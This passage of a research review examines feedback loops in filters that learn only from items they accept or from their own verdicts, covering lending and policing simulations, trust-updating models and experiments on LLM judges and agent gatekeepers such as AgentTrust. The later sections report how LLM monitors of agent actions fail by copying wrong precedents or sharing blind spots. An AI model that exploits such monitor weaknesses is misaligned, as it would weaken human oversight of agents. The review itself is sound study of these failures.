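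A well-calibrated filter can still be a poor one. A filter is calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the items it rates at 70 percent turn out to be good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) constructs a case in which outcomes closely follow whatever is predicted. If the filter predicts a probability p of at most 0.5, the item is good with probability p + 0.01, and if it predicts more than 0.5, with probability p − 0.01. If the filter switches at random between 0.5 and just above it, half the items will be good, as predicted, but its squared error will be about 0.25, no better than guessing a coin toss. A filter that always predicted 1 would have an error of only 0.01, because 99 percent of the items would then be good. A filter that always predicted 0 would have the same error with 99 percent of the items bad, although the operator would surely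 prefer the filter that always predicted 1.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond better to it. They then die sooner, and the model separates short from long survivors at least as well as before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that if a model is well calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment, it has not changed outcomes and so was not useful for decisions. Falling accuracy can be a good sign if doctors use a warning to prevent what the model predicted.

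### Retraining without labels for rejected items

The convergence theorem assumes that the operator sees the true outcome of every item, including rejected ones, just as the hospital learns what happened to the patients it didn't treat. Valdrighi and colleagues drop this assumption. Their operator sees the features of every item but learns its label only if the model's score reaches a fixed cut-off. This is the selective labels problem in a setting where the data may also change in response to the model.

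The earlier example of two groups in which every case is good comes from this setting. A feature x equals −1 for 90 percent of applicants and +1 for the other 10 percent. The model gives each applicant a score of θx, where θ lies between 0 and some limit B, and accepts scores of 0 or more. It estimates the probability that an applicant is good as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). If every label were visible, the average loss would be

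0.9·ln(1 + e^θ) + 0.1·ln(1 + e^(−θ)).

This rises with θ over the allowed range, so the best choice is θ = 0, which gives everyone a score of 0 and accepts them all.

Now start at θ = 0.1. Applicants with x = −1 score −0.1, and the model rejects them. All remaining labels come from the group with x = +1, where the loss is ln(1 + e^(−θ)). This falls as θ rises, so retraining moves θ all the way to B and keeps it there. With B = 3, the figures are:

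| θ | Share accepted | Average loss on accepted cases | Average loss on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.05 | 2.75 |

The operator sees only the third column, in which retraining has nearly eliminated the error. But the model now gives the rejected applicants a 5 percent chance of being good, although all of them are good. The retrained model is as far from the correct one as the parameter range allows, even though nobody changed their behavior in response to the filter.

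### Planning for the worst on unseen items

Valdrighi and colleagues propose to keep the rejected items in the training data and assign them a pessimistic loss. This requires some knowledge of the missing labels. For each rejected item, the operator supplies a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the probability that it is good. If Δ is the loss when the item is good minus the loss when it is bad, then the expected loss is the loss when bad plus Δ times the probability of being good. That is a straight line, so its highest value lies at one of the two limits. They replace this maximum with a smooth formula that is always slightly higher:

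worst-case loss = loss if bad + ln(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)).

Accepted items keep their ordinary loss. An operator who has no prior information can set l = 0 and u = 1, which pulls the prediction for an unseen item toward one half.

In the example with two groups, retraining with limits of 0 and 1 for the rejected group gives θ = ln(10/9), or about 0.105, instead of 3. But any θ above 0 still rejects nine applicants in ten, so without outside knowledge the method changes no rulings. If the operator knows that at least one in nine of the rejected applicants is good, the lower limit rises to 1/9, the best fit becomes θ = 0, and the model accepts everyone.

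Valdrighi and colleagues bound how far one round of their method can land from a round with full labels. For logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, the distance is at most

(R/γ) × (share of items rejected) × (average width of their intervals, u − l),

where R is the largest size of an item's feature vector. Over many rounds, the model eventually stays within κ/(1 − ρ) of the stable model, where κ is the largest possible gap in a single round. The result doesn't prove that the method converges, and it requires ρ to be below 1, a condition that a hard cut-off can break. The bound can also be very loose. In the example with B = 3 and no outside knowledge, it is about 20, although the whole parameter range is only 3 wide and the actual gap is 0.105.

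The method narrows the intervals by using accepted items that resemble the rejected one. It needs a constant L, the maximum change in the probability of being good per unit of distance between two items. If L is 0.15 and 40 percent of accepted items at a distance of 0.5 are good, the rejected item's probability of being good is between 32.5 and 47.5 percent.

The main test is a simulated lending market based on FICO credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The model accepts anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least half. Credit scores then rise for applicants who are actually more likely than not to repay and fall for the others. In both cases, the higher the model's prediction, the larger the change. The training objective also penalises differences in average score between Black and white applicants.

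With L set to its correct value of 0.15, the intervals for rejected applicants shrank to an average width of 0.08, running from about 0.16 to 0.24. The final model had a loss of 0.336, close to that of a model trained with every label, and was 0.212 away from the stable model. Retraining on accepted applicants alone produced a model further from the stable one, and adding accepted cases from earlier rounds barely helped. A standard statistical correction diverged, probably because it assumes that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance.

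The distance to the stable model is a poor guide to practical performance. When Valdrighi and colleagues set L 50 percent too high, the distance grew to 0.282, but the loss stayed at 0.336. In two versions with stronger reactions, a rival method matched the loss of the fully labelled model despite ending further from the stable model. That method fills in missing labels with the model's own predictions, so it is similar to verdict feedback but milder. It probably succeeded partly because repayment rates in this setting vary smoothly with credit score, which makes accepted applicants informative about rejected ones.

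Choosing L would be harder for a bug-report filter, because there is no obvious unit of distance between a terse report and a detailed one. The operator can't estimate L from accepted items alone, because two populations can match on every accepted item and differ completely on the rejected ones. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest asking experts for a cautious upper limit or accepting some cases at random to estimate one. Their estimate of the limit was 0.457 with 200 random acceptances, three times the true value, and 0.207 with 10,000. Using the estimate from 2,000 acceptances, 0.287, raised the loss by only 0.001.

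### A guarantee of stability for any reaction

Farina and Perdomo prove that a large class of ordinary learning methods reaches stability however the population reacts, even if it reacts in sudden jumps. These are no-regret methods, whose average loss over time comes to be no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The operator deploys a sequence of models and then uses a mixture of them, drawing one at random for each prediction. If the total regret after T rounds is Regret(T), no single model can beat the mixture by more than Regret(T)/T on average, measured on the data that the mixture produces.

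The proof is short. Regret already compares the deployed models with any fixed alternative on the data that arrived, and each model's data came from its own deployment. The rest is sampling noise, which averages out to zero.

For the source that turns careless at a score of 0.5, the operator can fit the score to the entire history instead of only the latest round. Starting from 0, the score then runs 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and approaches 1/2. A version of the guarantee also covers data that depend on every model deployed so far, which suits trust scores that draw on many past rulings.

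Reaching stability this way can take many deployments. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) present a different algorithm that needs far fewer. Each time the permitted error is halved, the algorithm needs a roughly fixed number of additional deployments, proportional to the number of parameters. They also prove that when ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the resulting mixture gives a single stable model.

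This is consistent with the example of Valdrighi and colleagues, because stability is relative to the data that the operator defines as the outcome of deployment. The theorem allows any distribution map, including one that contains only accepted items. On that map, θ = 3 in the example is stable because it fits the accepted cases better than any other permitted value. A no-regret method that starts at θ = 0.1 will move toward this value, and the result will be stable, as the theorem guarantees. Valdrighi and colleagues instead measure how far the result is from the model that the operator would have reached with every label.

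The theorem also applies to verdict feedback. If the operator records every rejected applicant as bad, no labels appear to be missing. The best fit is again θ = 3, now with a loss of 0.05 on all the traffic instead of only the accepted tenth. Farina and Perdomo say their result explains why common methods avoid runaway feedback, in which each retraining makes another necessary. Lock-out is the opposite failure, because the loop has already stopped changing. Farina and Perdomo also acknowledge that stable solutions can have the highest possible loss after deployment, and they leave open what conditions would rule this out.

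Random audits would extend the guarantee to rejected items. If the operator checks items at known random rates and applies the propensity correction to their losses, the corrected losses add up, on average, to the total loss on all traffic. The same theorem then implies stability on all traffic. Learning would be slower, however, because the regret bound grows as the audited share shrinks. The theorem also guarantees only a stable filter, which may not be the best one the operator could deploy.

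## Simulations and laboratory experiments on learning only from what one accepts

Researchers can use simulations to measure how quickly a filter settles on a wrong answer and how large the error becomes, because they know the truth about every case, including those the simulated decision-maker never examined. A proof that a filter can settle on a wrong answer rarely provides either measurement. Laboratory experiments test whether people make the same mistakes and what kind of feedback corrects them.

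### Patrols that follow their own records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that sends police to wherever past records show the most crime. Each day, one officer visits one of two districts, chosen with probability proportional to the number of incidents on its record, and adds any incident discovered there to that record. This is the Pólya urn again, except that a draw adds a ball only if the officer discovers an incident.

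If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting records. If the rates differ at all, the share going to the district with more crime approaches 100 percent. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, the lower-crime district ends up with almost no patrols, although allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give it 48 percent.

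This can take a very long time. In the model, the quieter district's record grows roughly like the busier district's record raised to the power 10/11, so the busier district's record has to grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of the quieter record to the busier one halves.

The process is much faster when crime rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues ran the model on two districts of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past incidents and estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Each record had a 1 percent chance of expiring each round. Over 1,000 runs of 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the first district, which should have received only 56.7 percent of them. Expiry keeps the totals small, so each new incident shifts the shares more. Forgetting old records therefore makes this error worse, though it may seem a natural way to undo old mistakes.

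Residents' reports of crime don't depend on where the officer goes. If these reports carry the same weight as incidents the officer discovers, the first Oakland district's share under the model's formula is about 60 percent, much closer to the correct 56.7 percent. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both districts, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

Their remedy is to discount each discovered incident by how likely the officer was to be there. Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10 percent and the officer spends 90 percent of days in one of them. In 1,000 days the officer discovers about 90 incidents there and 10 in the other. The software then discards 90 percent of the incidents from the first district and 10 percent from the second, which leaves about nine of each. Dividing each incident's weight by the officer's chance of being in that district (its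 propensity) would achieve the same balance without discarding any incidents.

Ensign and colleagues also applied the rule to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program itself. In 300 simulated runs of one year each, the uncorrected predictions varied widely between runs, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the true ratio. The correction can't work for a district that gets no visits, because no one can discover incidents there.

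A trust score based on the beta formula avoids this particular runaway feedback because it divides a source's good items by all its items whose quality the gatekeeper learned. Ranking sources by raw counts doesn't avoid it. If a security team always starts with reports from whoever has found the most confirmed flaws, its attention adds to those counts, just as patrols add to crime records.

### Groups that a lending model never approves

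Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, study models that keep rejecting everyone who shares certain features, however often the operator retrains them. They call this censoring.

Chien and colleagues simulate a lender that uses logistic regression over 12 rounds. Each round has 100 new applicants and some whom the model rejected earlier. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above one half, sees whether they repay, and retrains the model. To create an initial error, the researchers mark 15 percent of the population as a group and delete from the starting data every member of that group who repaid.

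In their basic setting, the lender approved none of the group in any round. With representative starting data, it would have approved 58.6 percent. Chien and colleagues evaluate a model by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen good applicant above a randomly chosen bad one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The problem did not show up in the lender's own data, where the biased model scored 0.795, slightly better than the 0.779 of the model with representative data. On an unbiased sample of all applicants, the biased model scored 0.671 and the other scored 0.777.

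Besides biased starting data, a temporary change in the approval bar can shut a group out. In another simulation, the lender changed its bar in the first round only, and the group stayed shut out in every later round. An operator who tightens a filter during a wave of spam might therefore not get the old behaviour back by restoring the old setting, if the filter has retrained in the meantime.

Errors in the labels can have the same effect. In a worked example, 70 out of 100 cases in a group are good, but the records wrongly show 40 percent of the good ones as bad. Only 42 cases then look good, so a model with a cut-off of one half rejects the whole group. An auditor who often misreads terse bug reports could mislead a filter in the same way.

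Chien and colleagues test two main remedies. One is to approve 1 percent of rejected applicants at random. The other is recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what changes would get them approved. The simulations assume that everyone follows this advice before reapplying. In the basic setting, the changes also make applicants more likely to repay. In a setting called "gaming", they mostly just raise the model's estimate of that likelihood.

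| Remedy | Group approved, basic | Ranking accuracy, basic | Group approved, gaming | Ranking accuracy, gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.671 | 0.4% | 0.697 |
| Random approvals | 14.6% | 0.738 | 17.1% | 0.763 |
| Recourse | 41.6% | 0.727 | 28.4% | 0.707 |
| Both | 53.0% | 0.738 | 45.3% | 0.732 |
| Representative starting data | 58.6% | 0.777 | 65.5% | 0.799 |

Chien and colleagues recommend combining recourse with random approvals when nobody knows which features affect repayment. The combination approved the largest share of the excluded group in seven of their eight settings. But adding recourse to random approvals did not improve the model's accuracy in the basic setting, and reduced it in the gaming setting. Judging by the table, random approvals alone are the better choice for an operator who mainly wants an accurate trust score.

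The eighth setting, whose model uses seven features, shows the risk of relying on recourse. Random approvals alone let in 27.1 percent of the excluded group, but only 15.7 percent when combined with recourse. Applicants who followed the recourse advice also became less likely to repay.

Recourse can also be impossible. In one simulation, applicants could not change the relevant feature enough to outweigh the model's penalty for their group, so none were accepted and the penalty remained. Similarly, following a bug-report filter's advice to add a test case won't help a newcomer whose trust score is so low that the filter would reject any report from them.

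Random approvals always work in the long run, but they can be slow. Suppose a filter rejects 100 items per round and releases 1 percent of them at random. If 1 percent of the rejected items come from an overlooked group, the operator will see an item from that group about once every 100 rounds, and one item is rarely enough to change the model.

### Trust based on how plausible a message seems

Sometimes a recipient never learns whether a message was true, even if they believed it. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares two ways of judging a source. Outcome-based updating checks the source's past messages against what turned out to be true, as when a manufacturer compares pregnancy test results with actual pregnancies. Expectation-based updating raises trust in a source if its message fits what the recipient already believes, and lowers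 it otherwise.

A model published by Olsson in 2011 makes the second strategy precise. Let P be the recipient's current probability that a claim is true, and let t be the average trust in the source, meaning the estimated chance that its next report is correct. When the source reports that the claim is true,

new odds of the claim = old odds × t/(1 − t).

At the same time, the recipient revises the weight given to each possible reliability x of the source:

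new weight of x ∝ old weight of x × [xP + (1 − x)(1 − P)].

Suppose a claim is false, and the recipient starts by giving it a probability of 0.5 and every source a trust of 0.67. One source wrongly reports three times that the claim is true. The recipient's belief in the claim rises to 0.67, then 0.80, then 0.90. Trust in this source rises from 0.67 to 0.75 because its later reports agree with a belief that its earlier reports created.

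A new source now correctly reports that the claim is false. The recipient's belief drops to 0.82, but trust in the new source drops to 0.54. After a second correct report, the belief is 0.80 and trust is 0.47. Since the recipient now considers this source more likely to be wrong than right, its third correct report pushes the belief in the false claim back up to 0.82. A recipient who had kept trust fixed at 2/3 would have ended at 0.5, with three reports on each side. If the honest source had spoken first, the updating recipient would have ended closer to the truth than to the false claim, so the order of the messages determined the result.

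Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, describe the 2018 simulations and extend them. A simulated agent received ten reports about one claim from a single source and updated its belief after each. The simulations covered 21 levels of source reliability and 21 base rates (how often claims of this kind are true), with 1,000 runs for each combination. When the agents did not know the base rate at the start, those that also updated their trust after each report were about as accurate as those that kept it fixed. A rival model by Bovens and Hartmann, in which a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, gave almost the same results. None of the agents could recognise a source that was usually wrong, because they started with mild trust and could not then distinguish consistently false reports from consistently true ones.

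When the Olsson agent knew the base rate, its trust came close to the source's actual reliability, at least where claims of that kind were nearly always true or nearly always false. Its beliefs were also noticeably more accurate than the fixed-trust agent's when the source was usually wrong. But with highly reliable sources and extreme base rates, its beliefs were less accurate, because it was so sure of the answer that it almost ignored the reports. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, likewise concludes that the strategy fails systematically in unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess if the background knowledge is accurate enough.

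A gatekeeper that learns from its own rulings therefore loses the most trust in sources that report surprising news. If it gives a certain kind of flaw a 5 percent chance of being real, the first report of such a flaw lowers its trust in the sender from 0.67 to 0.52, even if the report is correct.

Verdict feedback is an extreme version of this strategy. When P, the probability that an item is good judging from its content, is set to 1 or 0, Olsson's trust rule becomes the beta formula with one more good or bad experience. Values in between change the score less. For a source with no record, a terse report with P = 0.45 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.48, whereas counting it as a rejection would lower it to 0.33. An operator who must rely on the gatekeeper's own judgment can therefore reduce the damage from borderline rulings by recording probabilities instead of verdicts, but confident mistakes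 would do nearly as much damage as before.

Gatekeepers that start out identical can also end up disagreeing. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated groups of 30 to 90 agents that received evidence about the same claim. They counted a group as polarised if at least one agent was more than 99.9 percent sure the claim was true and another was equally sure it was false. Without communication, groups with fixed trust never polarised, but some groups with expectation-based updating did. Communication made polarisation more common under both strategies, and more so in larger groups.

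In a related simulation by von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019, *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*), communicating agents with expectation-based updating at first approached the truth faster than those with fixed trust. When the evidence was right 66 percent of the time, the fixed-trust agents later overtook them because some groups of updaters had settled into stable disagreement.

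Misjudging a source does little harm if many independent reports on the same claim arrive and each one at least moves the recipient's belief in the right direction. The 2024 paper points out that beliefs then still converge to the truth. A bug-report filter seldom has this protection, since it usually gets only one report of a given flaw.

People seem to use the expectation-based strategy, although the evidence is uneven. In Collins, Hahn and colleagues' *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), participants rated a source as more reliable after it made expected claims. Unexpected claims lowered the ratings in one experiment, but a similar experiment was inconclusive. In *We Might Be Wrong*, Collins and Hahn (2019) warn that the strategy can reduce accuracy by producing a kind of confirmation bias, which they say tracking outcomes avoids.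 Their comparison concerns claims that eventually prove true or false, whereas a gatekeeper that learns outcomes only for accepted items does not learn whether its rejections were correct.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. A learner avoids whatever caused a bad experience and so misses the experiences that could correct the impression, as in the earlier lock-out model with outcome feedback.

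Learning only from what one accepts can bias learners who calculate correctly. In a small example, a source's items are good half the time, and four people each face a different one of the four equally likely two-item sequences: good–good, good–bad, bad–good and bad–bad. If they all see both items, their estimates of the source's quality are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which average to the true value of 1/2. If each person leaves after a bad first item, the estimates are 1, 1/2, 0 and 0, which average to 3/8. The average is lower because the person with the bad–good sequence leaves before seeing the good item.

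The effect penalises erratic sources more than steady ones, because an erratic source is more likely to begin with a very bad item even if its average is the same. Denrell and March used this to explain why people and organisations that learn from experience become biased against risky options. They also found a bias against new options, because someone who gives up early on an unfamiliar activity never learns how well it would have gone with practice.

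The simulated lender of Chien and colleagues has the same problem, because it sees no outcomes for the group it rejects. With expectation-based updating, by contrast, agents keep receiving evidence but misread it because their expectations are mistaken. Releasing some rejected items would help the lender, but not a gatekeeper that judged those items by the same mistaken expectations. That gatekeeper would also need someone to establish independently whether the items were good.

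### Strangers and beans

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) tested whether missing feedback could explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* reports that the experiment had 120 participants, who each received €7.50 for a game of trust. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each one.

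Some participants learned after every decision whether the person in the video was trustworthy. Others learned this only after deciding to trust (outcome feedback), and a third group received no feedback. Overall, participants underestimated the trustworthiness of the people in the videos, even when they could earn money for accurate estimates. Those who always received feedback were less cynical than the other two groups.

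The experiment therefore supports the claim that selective feedback sustains unwarranted distrust. It doesn't show that selective feedback created the distrust, since participants who received no feedback were also distrustful. In a follow-up on repeated games, described in Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, Fetchenhauer and colleagues mention another possible origin. People may underestimate others as a precaution, since misplaced trust can be harmful.

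In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) removed the social element. Their participants played BeanFest, a computer game in which choosing a bean brings a good or bad result. The beans vary in shape from circular to oblong and have between one and ten speckles, and these features indicate which result a bean will bring (Fazio, *BeanFest*). A player who declines a bean doesn't find out what it would have done.

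Players learned to recognize the bad beans better than the good ones, because they found out they had misjudged a bean only if they ate it. Fazio and colleagues tried several ways to make players more willing to eat beans, but the difference disappeared only when the game also revealed the value of the beans players had declined.

Luck plays a smaller part here than in Denrell and March's account, because each type of bean always has the same value and a single taste would reveal it. Errors persist because players guess or misremember the value and then don't check. A gatekeeper can likewise keep rejecting a consistent source if it misjudges that source's style of writing.

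Players also carried these mistakes over to beans they had never seen. They gave more weight to a new bean's resemblance to a known bad bean than to its resemblance to a known good one, so they tended to expect new types to be bad. If a gatekeeper generalised in this way, a newcomer whose reports looked like those of a rejected source would start at a disadvantage, as members of the excluded group do in Chien and colleagues' simulations. These results don't show how far a particular AI model would do so, since the strength of these tendencies varies even among people. *Positive versus Negative Valence* (Fazio, Pietri and colleagues, 2015) treats them as basic differences between individuals.

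### Where AI gatekeepers differ from people

The same logic applies to any learner that gets no further information about what it rejects, but the size of the effect in people is a poor guide to its size in a filter. How readily a filter rejects sources at first depends on its training, instructions and cut-off, all of which the operator can change.

People also trust strangers for reasons that a filter lacks. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue in *Trust versus Rationality* that rational self-interest only partly explains why people trust others in economic games, and that social norms play a large role. These norms can lead a person to trust someone who seems likely to betray them, and the person can then learn something that a purely self-interested player would miss. A filter with a fixed cut-off never accepts a source that scores below it unless its operator adds a rule for doing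 so.

Unlike the players in these experiments, the operator of a filter can still get feedback on rejected items. A rejected bug report can stay in storage, and an engineer can take the time to check it months later. This doesn't work for an item whose value shows only in use, such as a loan or an action proposed by an AI agent.

Gatekeepers on different platforms could also correct part of the hot stove effect by exchanging counts of checked items instead of finished trust scores. In the example of the four people who walk away after a bad first item, their estimates average 3/8, but together they saw six items, three of them good, so the pooled record gives the correct value of 1/2. The gatekeepers would still have to rule separately. If they all blocked a source as soon as the shared score dropped, a bad first item on one platform would get the source blocked on every platform, and no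 gatekeeper would see the later good items that would have corrected the score.

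## Tests of AI judges that reuse their own verdicts

A language model can learn from its past rulings without retraining. The operator stores each item with the model's ruling on it. When a new item arrives, software finds the most similar stored items and copies them, with their rulings, into the model's prompt. The model then rules on the new item, and that ruling is stored too. If nobody checks the rulings before they are stored, this is verdict feedback as text instead of counts.

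A wrong precedent does more harm when precedents strongly sway the judge. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, measured this influence on 65 borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims. They showed each request to a model next to three near-copies and changed only the decisions recorded for those copies. Switching all three from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Warning the model that past decisions might be wrong cut the effect to 22 points, while telling it not to rely on them cut the effect only to 29.

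Four of the seven models followed the recorded decisions. The two largest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the mid-sized GPT-6.1 Terra did not. Some strong models may resist wrong precedents, but Yao and colleagues picked requests that were borderline for DeepSeek and may have been easier for the other models.

### Storing only what a second judge confirms

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tests a gatekeeper with this kind of memory. The gatekeeper sits between an AI agent and the systems the agent works on. Before each action runs, it decides whether to allow the action, issue a warning, send it to a human for review, or block it. Fixed rules handle obviously dangerous actions, such as deleting a whole file system. A language model judges actions whose danger depends on intent, such as retrieving a stored password, since an engineer debugging a program and a thief may both use the same command.

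For such actions, the gatekeeper can't simply reuse the ruling on the most similar stored action, because a harmless action and its harmful counterpart are often each other's closest match. In Yang's test, reusing that ruling was right about 58 percent of the time, roughly the same as guessing. AgentTrust therefore gives the judge the precedents as evidence and lets it reason about the new case.

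Yang compared four versions of the judge on 98 intent-dependent actions. The counts in the last column follow from the published percentages.

| What the memory held | Stored rulings that were correct | Accuracy | Correct out of 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 70% | 69 |
| Precedents with the true answers | 100% | 79% | 77 |
| The judge's own rulings, unchecked | 70% | 72% | 71 |
| Rulings on which two judges agreed | 97% | 84% | 82 |

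In the last version, a ruling by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered the memory only if the company's stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, had reached the same ruling. Out of every 100 candidate rulings, 70 were right and 30 wrong. The rule admitted about 60 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones, so it kept out nearly all the errors but also about one in seven correct rulings.

Requiring two judges to agree before a verdict becomes a precedent works only if the second judge seldom repeats the first one's mistakes, but models can share blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated 96 percent of another model's most confident errors. The rule also excludes cases where the two judges disagree, even though a judge probably needs precedents most in those cases.

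### How much 98 actions can prove

Yang concludes that unchecked memory is nearly useless and can poison a category of actions. The evidence for poisoning is a fall from 81 to 78 percent on 27 routine-looking monitoring actions, a difference of one action. The overall gain from unchecked memory was two actions. Both differences are well within chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge's own rulings slightly help or harm it.

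The gain of 13 actions from checked memory is harder to attribute to luck, unless the memory also changed many rulings in both directions. But the weaker judge may have learned mainly from Opus 4.8 and only a little from experience. Opus chose which rulings to keep, which passed on some of its knowledge. Without memory, Opus got 84 of the same 98 actions right, according to Yang's results by category, which is more than any version with memory. While the memory is filling, Opus has to rule on every candidate anyway, so an operator could use its rulings directly. A test with two equally capable judges would be fairer.

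The starting accuracy of 70 percent also looks low. If the judge without memory was Sonnet 4.6, as the admission rule suggests, its 84.1 percent accuracy on the full set of 189 actions would mean it ruled correctly on 90 of the other 91. Opus got 77 of those right. The memory experiment probably used a different prompt or model setting, and a better prompt or setting might have left fewer errors for the memory to correct.

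Yang treats the 79 percent achieved with true precedents as a ceiling, yet checked memory reached 84 percent. The difference could easily be noise. Even if the two versions disagreed on only the five actions that separate them, all five would favor the same version by chance one time in 16. True precedents may also not set a ceiling. When Yao and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 correctly labelled precedents, it agreed with human annotators 20 points less often than with no precedents. The facts of a precedent also affect the ruling. A guest whose shower runs cold after ten minutes seems to have little to complain about when compared with one who had no water at all. A memory of clear cases on which two judges agree might therefore guide a judge better or worse than a complete set of correct precedents.

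AgentTrust's other main result comes from a replay over 30 simulated streams of 1,500 actions each. Accuracy on intent-dependent actions rose from 71 to 80 percent as the memory filled, and the gatekeeper never blocked a harmless action outright. However, the simulation reused rulings that Yang had already measured with an empty memory and with a full, checked one, rather than having the judge rule afresh on each action, so the improvement was already present in those rulings. An early mistake could not lead to a later one, and Yang acknowledges that a replay can't fully test this risk.

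### From precedents to trust scores

AgentTrust's memory records actions but keeps no score for the agents that took them. A wrong precedent therefore affects every source that submits something similar, whereas a wrongly low trust score affects everything one source submits. A source can escape a wrong precedent by submitting something different. The two errors have similar effects when a source has a recognisable style, because a search for similar items will then mostly return that source's own past submissions.

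None of these experiments gives the judge a score for the source. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, where judges saw an earlier score for the item. They asked eight models, all now old, to mark fixed texts out of 5, sometimes adding a note that the text was a revision and had earlier received a score, chosen at random, below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the models gave lower marks when they saw the note, and acceptances fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1. In a further test of GPT-4.1 on a single text, the size of the earlier score made almost no difference to the effect. If judges treat trust scores the same way, a score of 0.45 could bias them as much as one of 0.26. But a score for the source is less informative about an item than an earlier score for the item itself, so the effect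 might well be weaker.

Seeing old labels also made GPT-4.1 less likely to correct errors. Given 222 messages that another classifier had mislabelled, it labelled 22 percent correctly when it did not see the old labels and 11 percent when it did. A second judge that checks rulings for a trust score should therefore see neither the first ruling nor the score.

With that precaution, an operator could apply Yang's admission rule to trust scores and count a ruling only if a second judge agrees. Suppose a source sends 100 reports, 80 of them good, and the first judge is right 70 percent of the time on both good and bad reports. It accepts 56 good reports and 6 bad ones, so the source's trust score based on those verdicts is about 0.62. If the second judge confirms rulings at the rates Yang found, 62 rulings count, about 48 of them acceptances, and the score rises to 0.78, close to the true share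 of good reports, 0.8. If the second judge instead repeats every one of the first judge's mistakes, 90 rulings count, 54 of them acceptances, and the score is 0.60, which is slightly worse than with no check but now appears to have independent support.

### Agents that copy their own mistakes

AgentTrust's replay could not show errors building up, but an experiment in which agents worked through a long series of tasks could. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. One wrote code to answer questions about health records (2,392 tasks), one planned short driving paths (2,000) and one labelled network traffic as harmless or as one of many kinds of attack (1,200). The last is itself a kind of gatekeeper. Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples and then followed one of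 four storage rules:

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All its own answers | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that matched the truth | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything made two of the agents clearly worse than storing nothing. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call experience-following. The more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembles the stored answer, whether or not that answer was right. To test whether stored errors were responsible, they let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced its past answers with correct ones. The agent that stored everything fell steadily further behind its corrected version. The agent that stored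 only accurate answers caught up with its corrected version and overtook it after about 2,000 tasks, which is another sign that storing correct answers may not set an upper limit on performance.

A language model's approval was an unreliable substitute for the truth. Using it helped greatly with health records, but the driving agent performed worse than the version that stored nothing. In intrusion detection, the model approved 983 of the 1,200 answers, but only about 728 were correct, so at least 255 of its approvals, about a quarter, must have been wrong.

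Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had been retrieved several times with poor results on average. When they judged those results against the truth, the intrusion detector's accuracy rose from 63.3 to 67.7 percent. When a language model judged them, accuracy fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, well below what the detector achieved with its original 100 examples. The same unreliable judge had already admitted bad examples to the memory, and its verdicts now caused good ones to be deleted. Deleting rarely retrieved records was much safer because it involves no judgment of quality. It shrank the same memory from 1,083 records to 163 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

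A gatekeeper that uses its own judgment to decide which precedents to keep can therefore perform worse than one that never learns. The best results in the table depend on knowing the truth about every case, which few gatekeepers do.

### Errors that survive deletion

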